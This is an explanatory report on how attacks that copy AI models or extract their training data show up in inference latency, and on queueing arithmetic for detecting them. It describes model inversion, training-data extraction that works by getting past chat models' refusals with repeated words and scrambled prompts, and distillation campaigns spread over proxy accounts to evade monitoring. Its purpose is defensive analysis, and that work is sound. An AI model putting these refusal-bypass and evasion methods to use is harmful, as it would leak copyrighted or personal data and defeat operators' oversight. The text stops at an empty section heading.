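# Inference latency and attacks that copy AI models or recover their training data

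## How AI services answer requests, and what the attacks try to take

An AI service is a trained model that runs on an operator's computers and answers requests that customers send over a network. Its inference latency is the time from a request's arrival to the last piece of output. Operators routinely log latency because customers dislike waiting and because slow answers often point to overloaded hardware. Some security guidance also treats latency as a possible sign of attacks in which somebody sends a service many prompts to copy the model or recover its training data. Whether these attacks change response times noticeably depends on what the service does while the customer waits and on what the attacker needs from it.

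### From request to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a prompt arrives, the service converts it into tokens and queues the request until the hardware has room. The model then runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) explains that prefill saves intermediate results, called "keys" and "values", for every prompt token in the KV cache, and that each decode step looks them up there instead of processing the prompt again.

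According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), prefill is limited by how fast the hardware can calculate, and decode by how fast it can fetch data from memory. Decode time grows in proportion to the length of the answer, while prefill time grows more slowly than the length of the prompt. Generating a thousand tokens of answer therefore usually takes far longer than processing a thousand tokens of prompt.

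Most services send tokens to the customer as they appear, so two waits are visible from outside. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output; it consists mostly of queueing and prefill. Inter-token latency is the gap between one output token and the next. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, give the sum for an answer of N tokens:

total latency = time to first token + (gap before token 2) + (gap before token 3) + … + (gap before token N)

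Suppose the first token takes 0.4 seconds and each later token takes 25 milliseconds. A 200-token answer then takes 0.4 + 199 × 0.025, or about 5.4 seconds. If the next customer asks for 400 tokens, the answer takes about 10.4 seconds, nearly twice as long, even though the service is no busier and is working normally.

Real gaps are less regular than that, partly because of batching. Serving one customer at a time would waste most of the hardware during decode, so services process many requests together. In older systems, a batch ran until every request in it had finished, so short answers had to wait for long ones. Continuous batching, described in *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), removes that wait by letting finished requests leave and new ones join between token steps. But all requests in a batch still advance at the same pace.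 *Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* (2026) models the length of a step as roughly the decoding time for the active requests, plus the prefill time for any prompt tokens admitted in that step, plus overhead. A very long prompt from one customer can therefore cause a pause for all the others at the same moment, even when the queue is empty. Time to first token also depends on other requests, which makes a slow response weak evidence about the request that received it. In *Mind the Delay* (2026), two copies of a model with identical queues can differ significantly in time to first token, because the queue does not show how many other answers each copy is decoding.

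The prefix cache, by contrast, reduces latency. Many prompts open with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. A service can keep the keys and values from one request and reuse them in the next, so that it runs prefill only on the new part. The match must be exact and start at the first token, because each token's stored results depend on everything before it. If the first word changes, the service has to recompute everything. Yan and Zhang report that prefix caching often reduces latency by up to 73%. Because space is limited, services typically discard the entries that have gone unused the longest, so the same prompt may be fast during a busy hour and slow after a quiet period. A sudden drop in time to first token can simply mean that many customers have started using the same template.

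Speculative decoding makes the later gaps between tokens depend on the answer's content. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which a small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in a single step. Several tokens come out in about the time of one when most of the guesses are right, but the answer slows down when the main model rejects most of them. Predictable text, such as a standard legal clause, therefore arrives faster than surprising text of the same length.

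An image classifier's response time depends almost not at all on the input. The service resizes the picture to a fixed size, passes it through the network once, and returns a label or a list of scores. A portrait and a square of random noise take about the same amount of arithmetic, and the length of the answer doesn't vary. The remaining variation in response time comes from the queue, waiting for a batch to fill, and the hardware. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* similarly distinguishes generative models from encoder models, which turn an input into a fixed representation without writing out an answer. Researchers developed model inversion largely on classifiers, where the response time carries very little information about what the customer sent.

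### Recovering the training data

Model inversion means reconstructing training data, or typical features of it, from a model's answers. It began with a study by Fredrikson and others of a model that suggested starting doses of the drug warfarin. An attacker who knew the suggested dose and most of a patient's record could try each possible value of a genetic marker and keep the one that fitted best. This works when the secret has only a few possible values, but it is impractical for a face, which in the images the researchers later used consisted of about 10,304 numbers.

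Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, got around this by turning the problem into a search. Facial recognition services commonly returned a confidence score along with a name. The attacker picks a name y and searches for the image x with the highest score for y, repeatedly making small changes that raise the score. With full access to the model's internals, the attack took between 1.4 seconds and 20 minutes to reconstruct an image. The team then asked crowd workers to pick the right person out of a line-up using only the recovered image. For one of the three kinds of model tested, the more skilled workers chose correctly close to 95% of the time. Results for the other two were worse but still well above chance. Rounding the scores before releasing them sharply weakened the attack.

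The attack can also work when a service returns a label and no score, although the team had remarked that this would seem impossible. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes how Kahla and colleagues inverted models from labels alone, by making small changes to an image and watching for the label to flip. The flips show roughly where the model's boundary around a person lies, and the attacker moves the image away from that boundary, towards the region where the model would still recognise the person despite small changes. A label carries less information than a score, so the attacker has to compensate, often with more queries.

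Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tested recent inversion attacks on biometric recognition models. They counted an attack as successful only if both the target model and an independent model recognised the reconstruction as the intended person. RL-MIA, which uses confidence scores, succeeded 54% of the time against a palmprint model. BREP-MI, which uses only labels, succeeded 63.33% of the time against an iris model that they had compressed to lower numerical precision. These results come from different data, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that hiding confidence scores is not enough to prevent these attacks. Liu and Zhu also describe LOKT, a label-only method in which the attacker uses the labels to train a stand-in model and then inverts the stand-in. Most of the heavy computation happens on the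 attacker's own machine, where the operator cannot time it.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks that inversion produces representatives of a class, which are images that resemble those in the training set. It says inversion cannot directly reconstruct the training records. In face recognition, a representative is still harmful because each class is a person. For a class such as "cat", it would reveal very little about any one photograph.

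Training data extraction attacks try to recover the records used to train a model. Generative models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes get them to repeat it. Du and colleagues cite work that recovered large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by repeatedly querying it with different opening words; other studies obtained people's names, addresses and phone numbers. The strictest test of success is whether the model reproduces the original word for word. The attack doesn't involve searching over images, and a single extraction prompt can look like any other request for text.

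### Copying the model

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, its parameters (the numbers set during training) or its structure by querying it. For simple models, an attacker can recover the parameters with school algebra. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs, θ·x, and converts it into a probability y. Anyone who sees y can reverse the conversion, since log(y / (1 − y)) = θ·x, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With as many independent equations as weights, the attacker can solve for all of them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that this approach is much harder with deep neural networks, where the equations are difficult even to write down.

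Attackers who target a large model more often try to copy only its behaviour. They choose a set of inputs, collect the answers, and train a substitute on the pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe choosing the inputs as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the limited set of queries that reveals the most about the target. They also credit Jagielski and colleagues with replicating some networks exactly, but NIST cites work by Jagielski and colleagues for the seemingly opposite conclusion that exact extraction is impossible and an attacker can at best obtain a different model that performs similarly. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "exact". Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters without changing any answer, so an attacker could not distinguish the two versions with any number of queries. An operator worried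 about a competitor would care mainly about whether the copy gives the same answers.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In the same paper, Liu and Zhu used the full-precision model to teach the compressed one and recover lost accuracy. Distillation is ordinary engineering when the model's owner permits it, but without permission it is a form of model extraction. The requests may be identical in both cases, which makes extraction hard to detect from traffic alone and even harder from response times alone.

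### Terms that shift between sources

"Model inversion" has several meanings. *Input Extraction*, a page from the US research organisation RAND, uses it for attacks that recover what users typed or uploaded, and treats training data extraction separately. Liu and Zhu use it for attacks that recover either training data or user inputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) limits it to training data but includes attacks that use a model's internal gradients and embeddings as well as its answers. An operator who reads that a tool "detects model inversion" should check which meaning its maker intended, because recovering a customer's prompt involves quite different traffic from recovering a training photograph. From here on, model inversion refers only to attacks that recover training data through the model's answers. Attacks on other users' prompts are described as such.

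"Side channel" needs the same care. In computer security it means information that leaks through how a system behaves, such as its timing, and not through its answers. Response times can be a side channel in two senses:

- The operator reads them as indirect evidence that somebody is attacking the service.
- The attacker reads them to learn a secret, for instance whether another customer has recently sent a prompt with the same opening and so left it in the prefix cache.

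An operator can see the queue, the batch, the cache and every account's traffic. An attacker can see only the timings of their own requests, made less precise by the network, but can choose those requests freely and repeat them. Researchers have shown many times that timing can leak secrets to an attacker. This is not evidence that timing reveals attacks to operators, because an attacker can learn a great deal from a difference of a few milliseconds that adds no noticeable load to the service.

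### The claim to be tested

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) treats latency in the operator's sense. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project under the standards body OASIS, and the framework's editors include staff of IBM, Cisco and Microsoft. The framework is dated 27 October 2025, and CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) announced it on 20 November. CoSAI wants operators to log several fields, including latency_ms, the response time in milliseconds. It writes that abrupt rises or falls in latency "may indicate resource exhaustion attacks, model misuse, or service degradation due to adversarial workloads". Another table, closer to the attacks described above, lists latency with token usage, confidence and endpoints as data for detecting data exfiltration and "model scraping". A later part on system architecture touches on the attacker's sense by warning of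 model extraction through timing.

CoSAI gives no threshold or baseline for latency_ms, and no measurement of how an attack changed it. It offers general advice to set clear alert thresholds and calibrate baselines to avoid false alarms, but an operator would have to work out both from scratch. The executive summary lists "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a response playbook, but none of the six playbooks CoSAI wrote covers extraction or inversion. One of the six includes a detection threshold, an anomaly score of 0.85, for spotting poisoned training data.

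The statement is a sensible reason to log response times, and it is easy to act on. Its claim about detection is hard to get wrong because it covers both increases and decreases and uses only the word "may". The logged field is also a single total, so it can't distinguish a longer answer from a longer queue, or another user's very long prompt from a missed cache entry. All of these happen every day on a healthy service.

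To be testable, the claim would have to be that response times differ from what prompt length, output length and load would predict while someone is inverting or extracting a model. This difference is the residual latency. It would also have to be large enough for an operator to detect without flagging many harmless accounts.

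## What the traffic of each attack looks like

An attack can slow a service only through the requests it adds, so testing the latency claim starts with how many requests there are, how fast they arrive, how many accounts send them, how long the prompts and answers are, and how closely they resemble each other. Researchers usually publish success rates and costs, while companies that disclose attacks on their own services usually publish totals. Most traffic rates can only be calculated by dividing one published total by another, which gives an average and hides any bursts.

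### Inverting a classifier

In a model inversion attack, the attacker sends an image, reads the score or label, changes the image slightly and repeats. The number of rounds depends mostly on how many values the attacker has to search over. Recovering the single genetic marker in the warfarin study took a handful of queries per patient, too few for an operator to notice.

Recovering a face takes far more queries. An attacker with the model's internals can calculate how to change all 10,304 pixels in one of Fredrikson and colleagues' images at once, but one who sees only the scores can change one pixel at a time and watch how the score moves. Each step of the search then takes 10,305 queries, one for each pixel and one for the unchanged image. A hundred steps would take about a million queries, or nearly 29 hours at ten queries a second.

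Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many pixels at random and averaging the results. Many later attacks search the settings of an image generator, a separate model that turns a few hundred numbers into a realistic face. Even changing these numbers one at a time takes only a few hundred queries per step. In a pixel-by-pixel search, the operator sees thousands of almost identical files, which a simple comparison would match. Images from a generator look like photographs of similar people, but their pixels can differ a great deal.

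Inversion attacks that use only labels query the model with many variations of the current image. The queries within a round don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them all at once, but the next round has to wait for the answers. The traffic therefore tends to come in bursts separated by pauses. LOKT is an exception because it trains a stand-in model first. Its queries look like those of a model extraction attack, and they stop once the stand-in is good enough, when the inversion itself has barely begun.

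An attacker can run any of these attacks from one account. Spreading the queries over several accounts makes the attack harder to recognise, because each account then sends only a scattered part of the sequence. Each query takes no more computation than an ordinary one.

### Extracting training data

Early attacks on language models relied on generating large amounts of text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until each had written a billion tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised, which they defined as matching the training data exactly for at least 50 tokens in a row. The same method worked badly on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of 50 million tokens came from memorised passages, apparently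 because the model's training as a chat assistant kept it from just continuing a text.

The team got around this by asking the model to repeat a single word forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then sometimes produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. Memorised text appeared about 150 times as often as with the Wikipedia snippets. For $200, the team recovered over 10,000 distinct examples, including the names and contact details of dozens of people. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports 27,171 examples for the same budget and 23 examples from Google's Gemini for $113. A patch has since stopped this particular attack.

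The attack's traffic consisted of very short prompts and very long answers. At OpenAI's mid-2023 price of about $2 per million output tokens, $200 bought around 100 million tokens. That is about 25,000 requests if every answer filled the model's limit of roughly 4,000 tokens, and more if the answers were shorter. The prompts would also have been almost identical, because some words worked over a hundred times better than others and an attacker would send the most effective ones repeatedly. Repeating them was useful because the model produced over 93% of the memorised strings only once.

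The 2025 study also describes an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. The attack undid the model's chat training, and the resulting model produced training data in more than 23% of attempts. An operator would see a customer's training job followed by requests to that customer's own model, as in normal use of the service.

More recent attacks need few requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen published books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The only text they supplied from each book was its opening words, which they asked the model to continue. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused or signalled the end of the book, or the query budget ran out.

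Two of the models complied at once. For the other two, the team sent altered versions of the opening instruction, with random changes to capitals, word order and characters, until one got through. They then measured what share of the book's words came back in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Altered openings sent | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered |
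|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |

These rows don't rank the models, because the team used different settings for each and reported the best run it saw. The counts also leave out the team's exploratory runs, though a real attacker would need some too. Most of the book experiments recovered 10% or less. The procedure failed at the first step on a novel published after the models were trained, as it should have. All four models are now old, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, when the 90-day disclosure period ended.

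An attacker recovered most of a novel from Grok 3 with about fifty requests in a single conversation. An alarm based on the number of requests could not catch this without also flagging a large share of ordinary customers. The attack on GPT-4.1 would be much easier to spot because it sent thousands of scrambled copies of one opening sentence, but it recovered the least text.

The lengths of the prompts and answers are also distinctive. Ahmed and colleagues capped each of Claude's answers at 250 tokens because longer ones triggered refusals. The 480 answers came to at most 120,000 tokens, or $1.80 at Anthropic's list price of $15 per million output tokens. Nearly all of the $119.97 must have paid for input, since each request included the text recovered so far. An operator would see prompts that grow by a few hundred tokens at a time and answers that keep stopping at the same length. A novelist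 who asks a model to continue a long draft could produce much the same log.

Each request has to wait for the previous answer, so one conversation can't run faster than the model writes, but the attacker can go slower. The researchers waited a second before retrying when Gemini returned an empty reply. They also found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted the identical one, so an attacker would benefit from spreading the work over a longer period.

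### Training a substitute model

Copying a simple model can take very few queries, about one per weight for a logistic regression. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, or about nine a second. A decision tree hosted by another company, BigML, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes, so either attack could finish before anyone checked the traffic.

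Attackers who target large neural networks collect examples instead. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists the queries that studies of language models have used: random words, Wikipedia passages, reading-comprehension questions, and questions chosen for a particular task or field. Random words look odd, but people send the other kinds of text to language models every day. According to the paper, signs of an attack may be weak in any one query and build up only over a traffic window, a batch of requests that an operator tests together.

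Model Leeching, an attack that Birch and colleagues published in 2023, shows what such a batch can look like. They put questions from SQuAD, a public collection of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, into one prompt template, each with its passage, and trained a smaller model on ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The queries cost $50, and the smaller model gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Such prompts share the same instructions word for word but contain different passages, and the answers are short because each is a phrase from the passage.

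Many legitimate customers also send traffic like this. An insurer that uses a model to extract dates and amounts from 100,000 claims would send the same template with a different claim each time and receive short answers. The similarity of the prompts shows that a program is writing them, but not what the customer will do with the answers.

Attackers can also choose each query based on earlier answers, which, as Zhao and colleagues explain, reduces the total number they need. However, they then have to wait for one set of answers before choosing the next queries. An attacker working from a fixed list such as SQuAD needs more queries but can send them in any order, at any speed and from any number of accounts, which makes the attack easier to disguise as light use by many people.

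### Recovering part of a model's parameters

An attacker can sometimes recover actual parameters from a large commercial model. Carlini and colleagues did so in 2024, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using a feature of how language models choose the next token. The model first summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, h, where d is called the hidden dimension. Its last layer then multiplies that list by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

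z = W·h

The vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more, but each score list is computed from only d numbers. Anyone who collects more than d lists will find that only d are independent and the rest are combinations of those, so counting the independent lists reveals d. The lists also reveal W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

The researchers recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack did not recover the rest of the model, which holds nearly all of the parameters. After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies restricted the interface features it used.

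Of all the language model attacks, finding a model's hidden dimension would be the easiest for an operator to recognise from the request log, because its traffic would look quite unlike that of the others. To find a hidden dimension of 2,048, the attacker needs the scores of at least 2,049 tokens for each of at least 2,049 prompts. Services do not return scores for 50,000 tokens with each answer, but suppose one returns scores for five tokens that the attacker chooses. The attack then takes 410 requests per prompt and about 840,000 in total. Each request contains a short prompt and asks for a single token of output, and hundreds in a row differ only in one setting. No request depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them as fast as the rate limit allows.

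### The disclosed distillation campaigns

The largest attacks on record are distillation without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, but the number varied widely. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

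Google disclosed a smaller campaign in the same month. It involved more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which cites NBC News. Depending on how long the campaign lasted, 100,000 requests would average about 1.2 a second over one day or 0.04 a second over a month.

By September the reported numbers had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, and calls this the largest distillation attack Anthropic has measured. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. OpenAI's figures are much smaller. Its 30 September post, *Disrupting a coordinated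 model-distillation campaign*, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the model's hidden working on a task. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the peak as 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Per account | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
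| Three companies, Claude | disclosed February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | 667 | unknown |
| Xiaomi, Claude | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 267 | 0.23 |
| Alibaba, Claude | busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 857 | 35 |
| Zhipu, Claude | 10 days, June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek, Claude | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | undisclosed | unknown | 10 |
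| Moonshot, Claude | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 0.35 |
| Partly Moonshot-linked, OpenAI | 2 days, July 2026 | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 4 | 0.09 |

The first two columns of numbers come from the companies, and the last two are calculated by division. The Zhipu row assumes that all 273 accounts, and no others, took part during the same ten days. The rates are averages, so traffic can be much heavier at times.

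The number of requests per account varies about 700-fold, from 4 to 2,823. At the low end, an account in OpenAI's peak sent two requests a day that fitted an extraction pattern, and the whole group sent one every 11 seconds. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted the pattern, so those users may have sent many others. At the high end, Zhipu's accounts averaged about 282 exchanges a day, which a programmer running a coding agent could easily reach. Alibaba's accounts were busier still on the peak day, with about one exchange per account every 100 seconds around the clock, which a person could not keep up without a program.

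OpenAI's investigation also found a wider group of more than 15,000 users with related prompt patterns, nearly four times the number in the two-day peak, according to a news agency report in the Tribune, *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. An operator who looked only at the busiest days would have missed most of the accounts.

The requests differ in content as much as in volume. In February, Anthropic described prompts that asked for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. A single such prompt looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical, synchronized patterns and shared payment methods. Some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and others asked it to write out the reasoning behind an answer it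 had already given. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Several of the later campaigns look much more like ordinary use, because ordinary users wrote the prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests from their own customers, who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model, and showed them Claude's answers. Xiaomi later replayed its customers' conversations and coding sessions through Claude. These prompts vary in topic, language and length as widely as any real traffic, and coding sessions can be very long. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. That would leave a repeated string in otherwise varied prompts and presumably make the answers longer.

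Other campaigns tried to recover reasoning that the services hide. The usual method was to take an encrypted or referenced record of the model's reasoning from one conversation and ask the model to write it out in another. Before one large attack, a company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and kept the few that worked. These trials resemble the altered openings in the book experiments. In both, many variations failed before a long run of requests that used the ones that worked.

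Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies often rent accounts from proxy services, which run large pools of them and replace any that Anthropic bans. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An account in such a pool therefore does not correspond to a single person or attacker, so dividing the total by the number of accounts shows how thinly the work was spread but is little guide to how any one user behaved.

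Some distillation generates no attack traffic. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. The requests came from real customers, so nobody could have told from their number, wording or timing that the answers would later be sold.

### Attribution and denials

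The traffic figures come from companies accusing their competitors, so the evidence deserves some scrutiny. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, other firms that had seen the same actors. It said some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the match. Anthropic also has an interest beyond its own losses, since it cited the campaigns in the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

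OpenAI disclosed less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

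The US government has since backed the general accusation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory does not name Xiaomi or SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses.

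Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile with the public record. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. This possible error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for dates, though it doesn't show that the distillation never happened.

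The advisory's advice on what to monitor is more useful for operators. It lists an account's usage relative to what its subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business. These signs would fit Alibaba's peak much better than the OpenAI users with four matching requests each. The advisory also says the companies switch automatically between direct access, cloud providers and resellers when one route is blocked, so that no single operator sees all of the traffic.

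Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said then that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial came before the September reports, and the advisory now says Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier called similar White House accusations "pure slander". Neither Moonshot nor the embassy addressed the request counts in these denials.

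Even if every attribution is right, those counts include only the campaigns that the companies recognised, mostly from repeated prompts, linked accounts and shared infrastructure. A campaign with varied prompts and well-separated accounts is less likely to be counted, so typical unauthorised distillation may be less conspicuous than the disclosed campaigns.

The table compares the traffic of each attack. Where the attacker can choose the pattern, the entry gives the one the method tends to produce.

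| Attack | Number of requests | Length | Similarity | Pacing | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | a handful to about a million | fixed | slightly changed images, or similar-looking faces | bursts, with a wait between rounds | one is enough |
| Repeated-word extraction (2023, now blocked) | roughly 25,000 or more for $200 | very short prompts, very long answers | almost identical prompts | free | one is enough |
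| Book extraction | about 50 to 1,000, plus up to thousands of altered openings | growing prompts, answers of capped length | the same short request each time | each request waits for the last answer | one is enough |
| Copying a simple model | 650 to 4,013 in the 2016 tests | short | random or chosen inputs | about 2 to 9 a second in those tests | one is enough |
| Training a substitute language model | about 100,000 for a single task | depends on the task | often one template with varied contents | free with a fixed list, in rounds if adaptive | one or many |
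| Recovering the last layer | hundreds of thousands or more | short prompts, one token of output | the same prompt with changed settings | as fast as limits allow | one or many |
| Disclosed distillation campaigns | 16,000 to over 151 million | varied, often with long reasoning | from near-copies to real customers' prompts | 0.09 to 35 a second on average | 273 to about 24,000 |

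## Working out whether an attack should slow the service

An attack can change a service's response times in two ways. Its requests add to the shared load, so all customers wait longer. Its requests may also take more or less work than ordinary ones, which changes their own response times. Researchers have measured both effects with ordinary test traffic and with attacks designed to slow a service down, but apparently not during attacks that copy a model or recover its training data. The figures below for copying and recovery attacks are therefore calculations, some based on measured hardware and some on invented examples.

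### Load on a service that handles one request at a time

The simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive at random, that processing times vary randomly around a mean, and that the service handles one request at a time. If λ requests arrive each second and the service can handle μ, then

mean time in system = 1 / (μ − λ)

The time in system, which includes both waiting and processing, depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ, so halving the spare capacity doubles the time.

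If a small service can handle 2 requests a second and normally gets 1.2, its utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is 60%. The mean response time is 1/(2 − 1.2) = 1.25 seconds, of which 0.5 seconds is processing. If an attacker sends 100,000 prompts over two days, about as many as the Model Leeching attack would need for its question set, that adds 0.58 requests a second. The spare capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.22 requests a second, and the mean response time rises to about 4.5 seconds, which customers would notice.

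If the attacker sends the same prompts in one day, requests arrive faster than the service can handle them and the formula no longer applies. The queue grows by nearly 1,300 requests an hour until the service starts refusing some. Spread over 60 days, the prompts add only 0.019 requests a second and raise mean latency by about 2.5%. The attacker gets the same 100,000 answers in every case, so a patient attacker can avoid almost all of the slowdown.

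Even the two-day version of the attack would barely slow a large provider's service. Suppose the provider handles 3,500 requests a second at 70% utilisation, so it could handle another 1,500. If all its machines worked as one fast server, the attack's extra 0.58 requests a second would increase the mean response time by 0.04%. The 35 exchanges a second on Alibaba's busiest day would increase it by 2.4%.

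Real machines don't share work that evenly. *Vesta* (2026) notes that the scheduler, which assigns each request to a machine, determines how busy each machine gets. A scheduler that sends prompts with the same opening to the same machine to reuse its prefix cache could concentrate a templated attack on a few machines. Those machines might slow down noticeably while the average latency of the whole service barely changed.

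How much a given attack matters also depends on how busy the service already is. The formula gives these increases in mean time:

| Utilisation before the attack | 1% more requests | 5% more requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1% | +5% |
| 70% | +2% | +13% |
| 90% | +10% | +82% |
| 95% | +23% | 20 times as long |

In the bottom row, the service is nearly full, so 1% more requests lengthen the mean response time by 23%, whether they come from an attacker or from ordinary customers. The change in response time is easier to spot than the change in the request count, but it is an unreliable sign of an attack because most small changes in traffic have other causes.

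*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes GateDrain, a different kind of attack that gives some idea of how much an attack can slow a service near capacity. GateDrain targets services that answer easy inputs on the customer's device and send hard ones to a larger model in the cloud. By making its inputs look hard, it increased demand on the cloud model 2.16-fold without sending any extra requests. In a case study of a service near capacity, other users' 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of their requests exceed, rose 2.26-fold to 12.8-fold. The increase depended on how irregularly requests arrived, so two operators with the same average load could see very different slowdowns.

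The length of the attacker's requests matters as well as their number. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) uses a version of the queueing model that allows for any mix of processing times, S:

mean wait = λ × (mean of S²) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Because the formula squares S, a few long requests can delay all the others. In the small service above, the mean wait before processing is 0.75 seconds. Adding 1% more ordinary requests would increase it by about 2.5%. If those extra requests took 5 seconds each, ten times the usual, the mean wait would rise by 76%, to 1.32 seconds.

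These are all long-run averages, and model inversion queries tend to come in bursts. If a face classifier can handle 200 images a second and normally gets 100, an inversion attack at a steady ten queries a second would raise the mean response time from 10 to 11 milliseconds. But the pixel-by-pixel search needs 10,305 queries for each step, and an attacker could send them all at once because none depends on the others. The queue would then take about 103 seconds to clear, and a customer who arrived just behind them would wait almost a minute. A rate limit on each account would prevent this. Without one, such a burst is probably the clearest case in which an inversion attack would show up in response times.

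### Load on a batched service

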